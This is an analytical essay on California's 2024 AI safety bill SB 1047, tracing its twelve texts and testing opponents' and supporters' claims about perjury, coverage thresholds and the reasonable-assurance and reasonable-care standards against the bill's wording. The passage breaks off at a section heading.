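# Misrepresentation and reasonable reading in the dispute over California's SB 1047

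## What was SB 1047, and how did its text change during 2024?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest and most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and did not address more common concerns about AI, such as bias and misinformation.

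Much of the fight over the bill concerned its wording. Supporters accused opponents of lying about it, and opponents replied that they were reading the text as written. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained that the bill had generated "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception". The committee also proposed rewriting several clauses that it found confusing or full of loopholes.

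### Compute, fine-tuning and open weights

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how an input becomes an output. In training, computers run enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The bill's definition of a "computing cluster" began at a theoretical 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster of exactly that size running at full speed would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the threshold. In June 2024 the privacy committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of that amount. Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, and it is useful to legislators because a developer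 can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model yet to test.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually to give it a skill or change how it responds. It can require very little data. The committee compared a leaked and possibly unreliable figure for GPT-4's original training, 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior starts to shift after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The first figure is about 65 million times the second.

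A developer releases a model with open weights by publishing the numbers it computes with. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. Outside researchers can also inspect the model, which they cannot do when it is available only through a company's website. The bill's texts and most of its critics called open-weight models "open source."

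### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the enrolled version sent to the governor, applied to developers of "covered models". These were models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or sufficiently large and costly fine-tunes of such models. The developer was whoever did the training or fine-tuning. Earlier texts had defined the developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, but excluded end users, application developers, computing clusters and some others. The privacy committee thought the exclusions invited evasion, and asked whether OpenAI would still count as a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model.

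Before training began, the developer had to have reasonable cybersecurity, the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model, and a written safety and security protocol. Most of the other duties depended on the protocol, which had to set out the developer's protections against "critical harm" and describe in detail how it would test for it. The protocol also had to state when the developer would shut the model down, specifically enough for an outsider to check compliance. The developer had to publish a copy, redacted only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with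 limited human supervision in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

The bill required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling such a harm before releasing it or using it beyond training and testing. The developer had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and to take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. The bill also required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2026. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Other provisions protected whistleblowers and required operators of computing clusters to identify their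 largest customers.

The bill did not require any official to approve a model before training or release. It gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue for an injunction, damages and civil penalties. The main penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model right at the $100 million threshold. The Attorney General could seek this penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

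### Twelve texts in seven months

When a California bill is amended, a new text replaces the old one. The bill's author may offer amendments, or a committee may demand them as a condition of passing the bill. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists twelve texts of SB 1047.

| Date (2024) | Origin | Main structural change |
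|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Introduced by Wiener | Covers models above 10^26 operations or of similar performance; developers must ask, before training, whether they can make a "positive safety determination"; a new Frontier Model Division oversees them |
| March 20 | Author's amendments | Performance test now compares a model with one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024; leniency for good-faith errors in the safety determination |
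| April 8 | Senate Judiciary Committee | "In 2024" gone from the compute test |
| April 16 | Author's amendments | "Positive safety determination" becomes "limited duty exemption", and seeking it becomes optional |
| April 30 | Author's amendments | Covered-model test and exemption as on April 16 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | Covered-model test and exemption still as on April 16; the Senate passes this version |
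| June 5 | Author's amendments | Performance test gone, $100 million cost condition added; "reasonable assurance" becomes the standard for the exemption |
| June 20 | Assembly privacy committee | Exemption gone; duties rest on "critical harm" and extend to "covered model derivatives"; outside audits mandatory; new Board of Frontier Models |
| July 3 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Compute-and-cost threshold kept; Wiener had agreed to rework enforcement and whistleblower protection with this committee |
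| August 19 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Frontier Model Division and perjury penalty gone; "reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" |
| August 22 | Assembly floor | Last amendments; both houses pass this wording |
| September 3 | Enrolled | Clean copy for the governor, no further amendment |

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, and the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on August 28. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In a line quoted by the privacy association IAPP, he objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

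The Assembly privacy committee made the largest single rewrite on June 20. Until then, a developer could avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying that a planned model lacked dangerous capabilities. The committee found it odd to ask for that judgment about a model that did not yet exist, and odder to exempt some very large models from a bill based on the premise that very large models are risky. It removed the exemption and made outside audits compulsory, initially from 2028. Earlier texts had left audits to the developer's judgment.

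Under the June 5 text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee looked the word up in a dictionary and concluded that the clause arguably did not ban release and only required a developer to try its best. The June 20 text made a small repair, replacing this with a plain prohibition. The loose wording had made the bill weaker than its author presumably wanted, which is a counterexample to complaints that the bill's ambiguities all made it stricter.

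The Assembly Appropriations Committee voted for the August changes on August 15, and the new text followed on August 19. The European Audiovisual Observatory described the changes as a response to industry advice and highlighted the removal of the penalty for perjury and of the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office that was to receive developers' certifications. Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, listed the move from reasonable assurance to reasonable care and new protections for open-weight models. She also cited a report by the news site TechCrunch that many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and that Wiener had not taken all of the company's suggestions. This is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the August package as a whole, but weaker evidence about any particular clause.

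### The covered-model threshold

The bill's reach depended on one definition, which changed in June. Wiener introduced the bill as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). This version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability. It also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

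The March 20 text tidied the performance test, and the April 8 text removed "in 2024" from the compute test. With that phrase, the compute test could be read as covering only models trained in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the phrase was left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove it. The phrase stayed in the performance test, where it set the year used for comparison. Under the California Legislature's April 8 text, the bill covered a model if its training compute was large enough that one could expect it to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

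Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. A test based on 2024 performance would therefore have covered smaller and cheaper models over time, and no version of the bill before June 5 set a minimum cost. "Sufficiently large" is vague, so it is hard to say how small a model the test would have covered. But a critic who warned in May that the bill might cover a modest company's model within a few years was extrapolating from a clause in the bill.

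Under the spring texts, the bill covered a model that met either a compute test or a performance test. The California Legislature's June 5 text removed the performance test and added a cost condition to the compute test. A model now had to exceed 10^26 operations, and that much computing had to cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing, as the developer reasonably assessed them. The law firm Orrick (2024) was explaining the new test to its readers by July 19.

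The two conditions coincide when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. Below that price, a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million and the bill does not apply to it. At half that price, a run would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. The spring definition would have extended to cheaper models over time, whereas the June definition would have covered only increasingly large runs as computing got cheaper. The privacy committee noted that the legislature might have to act again if dangerous models could be trained for less than $100 million. Its amendments let the Frontier Model Division adjust the compute figure from 2027 but gave it no power over the dollar figure. The enrolled text made the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for adjusting the compute figure and tied the dollar figure to inflation.

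### The parties

In the California legislature, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organizations that back it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group. Several former OpenAI and Google researchers also supported the bill, along with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning.

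The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup accelerator Y Combinator campaigned against SB 1047, and many of the disputed claims come from their side. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill with two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce's objections are among the most useful because it based its arguments on clauses quoted from the bill. Andrews listed Meta and members of California's congressional delegation among the bill's critics. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all have a stake in open AI development, complained in a joint letter that the bill's definitions were vague and its compute thresholds would soon be obsolete.

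OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI companies most involved, ended up with different positions. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the federal government should handle this kind of safety regulation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any of the bill's provisions. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that companies like itself could probably manage the bill's burden.

### Why the date of a claim matters

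On June 4, a critic could truthfully say that SB 1047 set no minimum cost and that a cheap model might be covered if it performed well enough. By June 5, that was no longer true. The perjury penalty was in the text until August 19. The Chamber of Commerce's complaint about the exemption applied to the bill as it stood on June 18, but not after June 20. Letters and blog posts stay online unchanged after a bill is amended, so a reader who finds one in September may mistake an outdated statement for a lie.

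People can make this mistake in both directions. A supporter who answered a May article by quoting the reasonable care standard was judging the article against wording that was not yet in the bill. The same caution applies to votes. The 32 senators who voted yes in May approved a version that included a performance test and an exemption but did not require outside audits.

The bill's text also sometimes lagged briefly behind announced changes. From August 15 to August 19, people following the bill knew that large changes were coming, but the current text was still the July 3 version. Someone who criticized the perjury penalty on August 16 described that text correctly, but was candid only if they mentioned that the penalty was about to be removed.

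## How can a misrepresentation of a bill be told from a defensible reading?

The date of a claim identifies which version of the bill to compare it with, but not how to compare them. Two days before the veto, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). It discussed four claims by opponents as misrepresentations, but conceded that one, about the shutdown requirement, was "more ambiguous". The dispute as a whole included false statements, contested readings and pessimistic forecasts. "Misrepresentation" is too broad a word for all three, and each takes different evidence to refute.

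### Ambiguous and vague wording

Wording is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. If a lease bans "dogs and cats over 20 pounds", the weight limit may apply to both animals or only to the cats, which matters to a tenant with a small terrier. Wording is vague if it has one meaning with unclear limits. A ban on "large dogs" clearly rules out a Great Dane and allows a Chihuahua, but a spaniel's owner can't be sure.

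A drafter can remove an ambiguity by picking one of the meanings. Vagueness is harder to remove, and legislators often choose it because they can't list every case in advance. In SB 1047, "refrain", which the privacy committee replaced in June, was ambiguous, and "mass casualties" was vague. A thousand deaths would clearly qualify and two probably would not, but the bill never defined the phrase, so no number marked the boundary.

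The bill's critics tended to treat vagueness and ambiguity as the same thing. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) put the sentence "SB 1047 is rife with ambiguities" directly under a heading that called the bill "troublingly vague". The firm's first example was the definition of artificial intelligence, which used words such as "outputs" and "environments" without defining them. But an undefined word is not necessarily ambiguous or even especially vague. Most words in a statute are undefined, and courts give them their ordinary meaning.

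### How a California court reads a statute

Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no court interpreted it. The best available standard for a defensible reading is how a California court could reasonably have read it. The California Supreme Court described the usual method in *Hoechst Celanese Corp. v. Franchise Tax Board* (2001), a tax case that Andreessen Horowitz cited in its letter. A court starts with the ordinary meaning of the words and reads each clause in the context of the whole statute. If the meaning is clear, it normally stops there. If the words reasonably allow more than one meaning, the court turns to other evidence, such as the problem the legislature was trying to solve and the bill's history.

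Some of the claims about SB 1047 can be rejected just by reading the bill's definitions in context. Andreessen Horowitz warned that the definition of artificial intelligence might "sweep in a wide array of ordinary tools". Y Combinator went further in a June letter, quoted in Wiener's (2024) *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, suggesting that the bill could apply to Google's search algorithm and that courts could easily extend it to "pedestrian software". The definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include a search engine, but the safety duties applied only to covered models, which the bill defined much more narrowly, so the claim depends on ignoring that second definition.

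Terms in a bill take their legal meaning. "Perjury" means the crime defined in the Penal Code, not any sworn statement that turns out to be wrong. "Developer" was easy for the public to misread because in everyday speech it means a programmer. In SB 1047 it meant whoever trained a covered model, which would nearly always be a company because of the cost of training. A warning about penalties for "developers" could be accurate in the bill's sense and still frighten programmers whom the penalties didn't cover.

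California courts often consult committee analyses, but they give little weight to one legislator's account of a bill, even its author's. Wiener's letters are therefore good evidence of what he wanted but weaker evidence of what the bill meant. Amendments are also hard to interpret. A legislature may rewrite a clause because critics read it correctly, or because they misread it and a rewrite is the easiest way to end the argument. Brookings thought that misconceptions had driven some of the changes to SB 1047.

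### Fair notice

Andreessen Horowitz also raised a constitutional objection. Because the US Constitution guarantees due process, a court can refuse to enforce a law so vague that people can't tell what it forbids. The firm cited three cases. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court held that laws must give "fair notice" of what they forbid or require. It set aside findings against two broadcasters because the regulator had changed its indecency policy after the broadcasts. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Court warned that a vague criminal law lets police, prosecutors and judges decide what the crime is. In *Butcher v. Knudsen* (2022), a federal appeals court found a registration rule for political committees too vague because its exception for minor activity was unclear.

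Andreessen Horowitz concluded only that vague laws "may be unconstitutional", and these cases support little more than that. Courts are strictest with criminal laws and with laws that restrict speech, as in *Davis* and *Butcher*. They tolerate more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties, such as most of SB 1047. They also tolerate more when a law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. "Reasonable", the vague word the bill used most, has a long history in negligence law.

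A critic who makes the fair-notice argument, that nobody can tell what a clause requires, cannot also state as fact that it requires the impossible. Y Combinator warned in a letter that the bill's terms could be "fodder for judges to interpret however they like", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. If that were true, judges could also interpret them leniently. Vagueness is a good reason to worry about a law and ask for better drafting, but it is not evidence that the worst reading is right.

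### Four kinds of claim

The test that follows from this depends on what it would take to refute a claim.

| Kind of claim | How to recognize it | Is it fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted by the text | No reasonable reading of the text in force supports it | No, though it may be an honest mistake |
| One side of an ambiguity | The text has two or more reasonable meanings and the speaker relies on one | Yes, if the speaker can argue for that meaning and does not present it as undisputed |
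| Worst case stated as certain | A vague standard might reach this far, and the speaker asserts that it does | Only if reworded as a risk |
| Prediction | It concerns how people would react to the law | It depends on the evidence; the text alone cannot refute it |

Brookings quoted an extreme example of a claim that the bill's text contradicts, that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail people for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research. Under the California Legislature's July 3 text, the division would review certifications, issue guidance and regulations, charge fees and advise the Attorney General, but it could not arrest or sue anyone.

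The bill was ambiguous about which companies it covered, and both sides overstated their answers. Y Combinator wrote that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burden. Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text contained no such condition, and cited the legal presumption that a state's laws stop at its borders. The firm was right about the text, which defined a developer by what it trained, regardless of its location. A court might still have ruled that offering a model to Californians was enough for the bill to apply, so Wiener's reading was plausible, but he presented it as a settled rule. He compared the bill to California's data privacy laws, although the main privacy statute, unlike SB 1047, explicitly covers companies that do business in the state.

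A fair complaint that a bill is vague can differ only slightly from a worst case stated as certain. The bill required developers to protect their models in ways "appropriate in light of the risks". *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reasonably asked how developers could comply when leading researchers disagreed about what was appropriate. A claim that no developer could ever comply would have stated a worst case as certain, because courts apply standards like this one without requiring experts to agree.

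The claim that companies would leave California was a prediction, so the text of the bill could not settle it. Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved or expanded to other states. Those decisions are weak evidence, since they came years before the bill and companies relocate for many reasons. The firm's better evidence was that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Wiener answered that people had predicted the end of San Francisco's technology industry before and had been wrong.

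### Lying and misleading

Comparing a claim with the bill's text can show that the claim is a misrepresentation, but not that the speaker acted in bad faith. The speaker may have read an old version or misunderstood a legal term, and a speaker can also act in bad faith without saying anything false.

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes lying from misleading. Roughly, liars say something they believe to be false, whereas misleading speakers say something true to create a false belief. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks whether her son is well. Her visitor knows that he has died but answers, truthfully, "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy," leading her to believe that he is still alive. Saul argues that misleading is not generally morally better than lying. It is easier to deny, however, because the speaker can point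 to the literal words.

Wiener made a similar distinction in his July 1 letter. He called Y Combinator's claim about jail "categorically false". Andreessen Horowitz had stated that the bill would create civil and sometimes criminal liability for model developers, which he called "misleading". That statement was literally true while the perjury clause was in the bill. Wiener objected that it implied startups were at risk. He said the bill did not cover them and that only people who lied to the government would face criminal charges.

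Andreessen Horowitz replied, correctly, that the bill had no exemption for startups, because coverage depended on the model and not on the size or age of the company. A startup with enough money to train a covered model would have had the same duties as Google, so Wiener's flat denial was too strong. But the firm overreached when it claimed that early-stage startups "routinely" had training costs above the $100 million threshold. Its evidence was that many startups, including several in its own portfolio, had raised more than that from investors, which does not show that they spent that much on computing for one model.

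None of this shows what either side believed. Establishing bad faith would require evidence about the speaker, such as a private message or a decision to repeat a claim after a clear correction.

### The claim that developers could go to jail

Y Combinator released its letter, signed by more than 140 startup founders, on June 21, 2024. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) quoted the disputed sentence in full. In that sentence, Y Combinator said that because of the perjury penalty, developers of AI programs "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Gardiner and Korte (2024), in Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento*, traced the argument to the bill's annual safety certification.

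The Assembly privacy committee's amendments were added to the bill only the day before, and Y Combinator's head of public policy told Politico that the letter was put together in under 48 hours. Its drafters may have started from the June 5 version, so it is only fair to check the claim against that text too.

The California Legislature's June 5 text required sworn certifications at up to three points. A developer that claimed the limited duty exemption before training had to certify its basis for the claim. Another certification followed capability testing, and developers without an exemption also had to certify their compliance every year. One clause came close to punishing a failure to anticipate harm. An exemption was "unreasonable" if the developer had overlooked foreseeable risks, such as those that another developer of a comparable model had already identified. But the penalty was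 the loss of the exemption, which left the developer with the bill's ordinary duties. A separate clause protected developers that made a good-faith error about the exemption if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until they complied.

Both clauses disappeared with the exemption on June 20. The California Legislature's July 3 text still required an annual certification under penalty of perjury, and another within 30 days of a model's first commercial or public use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certification, which had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how the officer had verified compliance. Y Combinator was therefore right that someone would have to make sworn statements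 about possible misuse, but that person would be a senior executive, not an ordinary programmer.

But an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong is not perjury. Under section 118 of the California Penal Code, people commit perjury when they willfully state as true a material matter that they know to be false. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), the standard jury instruction, adds that the defendant must have intended to certify falsely. A defendant who actually believed the statement is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. Suppose an officer swears, after testing, that a model poses little risk of helping anyone build a biological weapon, and someone then uses it to build one. If the officer believed the statement, it was not perjury. People who fail to anticipate a misuse do not know about it, so the failure cannot by itself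 make their statement a knowing falsehood. The text therefore contradicts Y Combinator's sentence, even with the word "could", because "simply" means that the failure is enough on its own.

Wiener made this argument on July 1, writing that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." He added that harms caused by a model and incorrect predictions about it would not count either. He was right about Y Combinator's claim, but his description of perjury as an "intentional lie" was a little too narrow. Under section 125 of the California Penal Code, stating something without qualification when one does not know it to be true is equivalent to stating a known falsehood. In *People v. Bass*, a witness had, at the very least, spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true, and the California Court of Appeal thought that this "might well constitute perjury".

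An officer might therefore have been in legal trouble for swearing that a model was harmless without having anyone test it, or for swearing, without checking, that the company had met every requirement. The jury instruction on honest belief would still apply, and a careful officer could reduce the risk by stating what the company had tested and how confident it was. Section 125 covers reckless claims of certainty, not a mere failure to foresee a misuse.

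Wiener also wrote of "criminal exposure that simply does not exist in the bill," a statement that was false taken alone but defensible in context. The official digest of the California Legislature's July 3 text stated that the bill expanded the crime of perjury. *Block SB 1047*, published by From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate of the extra incarceration costs to counties. But Wiener was discussing good-faith mistakes, and in the next paragraph he acknowledged criminal liability for people who intentionally lie to the government.

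One opponent made an accurate version of the claim. The introduction to a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could land a developer in jail for perjury, which is fair if "misrepresenting" means doing so knowingly. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted the certification clause correctly and noted that perjury carries up to four years, but the clause did not support its suggestion that a company might face a perjury investigation because a criminal had attached malware to an email written by its model.

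Andreessen Horowitz's August 2 reply to Wiener had a better argument. The firm accepted that he was "generally correct" about perjury requiring purposeful conduct, but argued that officers would have to swear to inherently imprecise matters. They would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them. The firm predicted that fear of getting this wrong would discourage AI development, and that lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, making the certifications less informative. It cited research on financial disclosure which found that more disclosure, beyond a certain point, was associated with worse decisions by analysts. It also expected the legal costs to hurt startups most, because large companies already had "armies of lawyers".

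This is a reasonable prediction, because people who face prison for a false statement may behave cautiously even if a conviction is very unlikely. Wiener had compared the certification to a tax return, which taxpayers also sign under penalty of perjury, but a tax return mostly concerns past events, while the certification partly concerned what strangers might do with a new technology. On the other side, Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* argued that deliberate lying is hard to prove. Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, though it also reported a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. Neither side had direct evidence of how much the clause would have deterred developers.

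Other parts of the reply were weaker. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that officers might face criminal liability for leaving out some dire consequence "regardless of likelihood", a worst case that ignored the knowledge requirement. The firm also corrected Wiener, saying the legal standard was willfulness, not intent, but the jury instruction for perjury requires both. It complained that developers would have to certify risks before their products were commercially available. That was true of the exemption in the June 5 text, but the text current on August 2 tied both certifications to a model's commercial or public use.

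Y Combinator's claim was already wrong about the earlier text, and the August 19 text removed the perjury clause it relied on. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities remained. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference because perjury convictions are so rare. A senior officer still had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, so some of the caution that Andreessen Horowitz predicted might have persisted.

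## Did "reasonable assurance" require proof that a model was safe?

From April to September 2024, opponents also warned that developers would have to "guarantee" their models were safe or foresee every conceivable misuse, which nobody can do. The legislature changed the relevant standard on June 5 and again on August 19, but the complaint hardly changed, so it was much better supported in the spring than in the fall.

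### From excluding a possibility to taking care

The strictest wording came first, in the California Legislature's April 8 text. A developer was exempt from most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for later modifications and a "reasonable margin for safety". A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause one of the catastrophes listed in the bill.

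Without the word "reasonably", the clause would have demanded certainty. In ordinary speech, thinking an event very unlikely is not the same as excluding the possibility of it, so a critic could fairly read the clause as requiring something close to proof. A court might have given "reasonably" more weight and required only good grounds. On either reading, the clause was a condition for the exemption. A developer that could not meet it could still train its model under the bill's ordinary duties, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

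Those ordinary duties already included the phrase "reasonable assurance", which the April text did not define. A developer without the exemption needed a safety protocol that provided reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms.

The California Legislature's June 5 text extended the reasonable assurance test to the exemption, so a developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. A new definition stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A smaller edit required the protocol's safeguards to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, where the April text had required them to prevent critical harm itself. No developer can promise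 that a harm will never happen, but it may be able to show that the remaining risk is low enough to accept.

After the exemption was removed on June 20, every covered developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model, or a derivative of one, that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The protocol also had to identify tests good enough to support that conclusion. The developer therefore needed good grounds for thinking the remaining risk was acceptable, but did not have to show that there was no risk.

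The August 19 amendments replaced assurance with care. In the final wording, which appears in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer had to "take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The same standard applied to testing for that risk, to putting safeguards in place before release, and to making a model's actions traceable to it. The text listed four considerations for judging a developer's care:

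- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

All four were "relevant but not conclusive". The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk applied no matter how careful the developer had been.

### Reasonable assurance in audits and reactor licenses

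In auditing, "reasonable assurance" is the confidence auditors need before giving an opinion on a company's accounts. International Standard on Auditing 200 describes it as a high, but not absolute, level of assurance. Auditors reach it by collecting enough evidence to reduce "audit risk", the chance that they approve accounts containing a serious error, to an acceptably low level. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the standards for audits of US public companies, treats audit risk as depending on how likely the accounts are to contain a serious error and how likely the audit is to miss it. For example, if the chance of an error were 20 percent and the audit would miss one error in ten, the audit risk would be 2 percent. Auditors check samples, and forged documents can fool them, so discovering a fraud later does not by itself prove that the audit was deficient.

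US nuclear law applies the phrase to the future, which makes it a closer match for SB 1047. Under section 50.57 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, the commission can license a plant to operate only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. Section 50.35 lets the commission permit construction of a plant whose design is unfinished, even with some safety questions still open, if there is reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve them by the time construction ends. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld this approach against unions that wanted a definite finding of safety before construction began.

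In a 2009 decision about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the commission declined to equate reasonable assurance with 95 percent confidence or any other percentage. It relied instead on technical judgment and compliance with its rules.

In both auditing and nuclear law, reasonable assurance means high confidence short of certainty. That fits the definition in SB 1047, and a California court might have borrowed the meaning from either field. But the phrase is workable in those fields because an auditor can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, and a reactor applicant has to satisfy a long list of engineering requirements. In 2024, no comparable rules existed for deciding when a developer had enough evidence about a frontier model.

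### Reasonable care and the cost of a precaution

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. Section 1714 of the California Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Under the state's standard jury instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The standard concerns conduct, so a driver who goes slowly on a wet road, brakes in time and still skids into someone may not have been negligent.

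Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how much care is enough in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Skipping the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. California's jury instruction does not include this formula, but it captures the idea that precautions should be in proportion to the risk.

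Suppose a model might enable a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. The table compares reasonable care with a requirement of at least 99.9 percent confidence that the attack will not happen. All the figures are illustrative, and the 99.9 percent did not appear in the bill.

| Chance of the attack | Expected loss | Available precaution | Expected saving | Required by Hand's comparison? | Required for 99.9% confidence? |
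|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 million | Costs $20 million, cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000 | $4.5 million | No | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | Costs $10,000, halves the chance | $25,000 | Yes | No |

When the chance is 1 in 100, the developer fails the confidence test until it spends the $20 million, even though the precaution costs more than four times what it saves. When the chance is 1 in 10,000, the developer passes the confidence test without doing anything, but reasonable care still requires the cheap precaution. Because the confidence test ignores cost, it can require more than reasonable care does when precautions are expensive, and less when they are cheap.

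The contrast was less sharp in the bill itself. From June 20 the developer needed assurance only that there was no *unreasonable* risk, and judging whether a risk is unreasonable probably involves some weighing of costs and benefits. Keeping a model off the market is also a precaution, though an expensive one, so under the final text a developer facing the 1 in 100 chance might have been unable to release its model even after taking every other worthwhile precaution. Nuclear law separates the two ideas more firmly. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, but may consider it when deciding on improvements beyond that level.

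Some critics thought that reasonable care could also demand the impossible. Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, quoted a blog commenter who applied Hand's formula to human extinction. The commenter reasoned that if AI threatens everything of value, the loss is infinite, and a reasonable developer must spend an infinite amount to prevent it. Even if the loss were capped at $100 trillion, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would justify any precaution costing up to $10 trillion. The commenter conceded that such a case would never reach court because nobody would survive to bring it.

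The calculation uses the wrong probability. Ten percent is a guess about the danger from AI as a whole, whereas Hand's comparison uses the amount by which one developer's precaution would reduce that danger. If a precaution lowered the chance of a $100 trillion loss by one in a million, it would be worth up to $100 million. The commenter was right that reasonable care becomes very demanding when the possible loss is enormous, but there is still a limit to what a developer would have to spend.

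### "Prove", "guarantee" and "certify"

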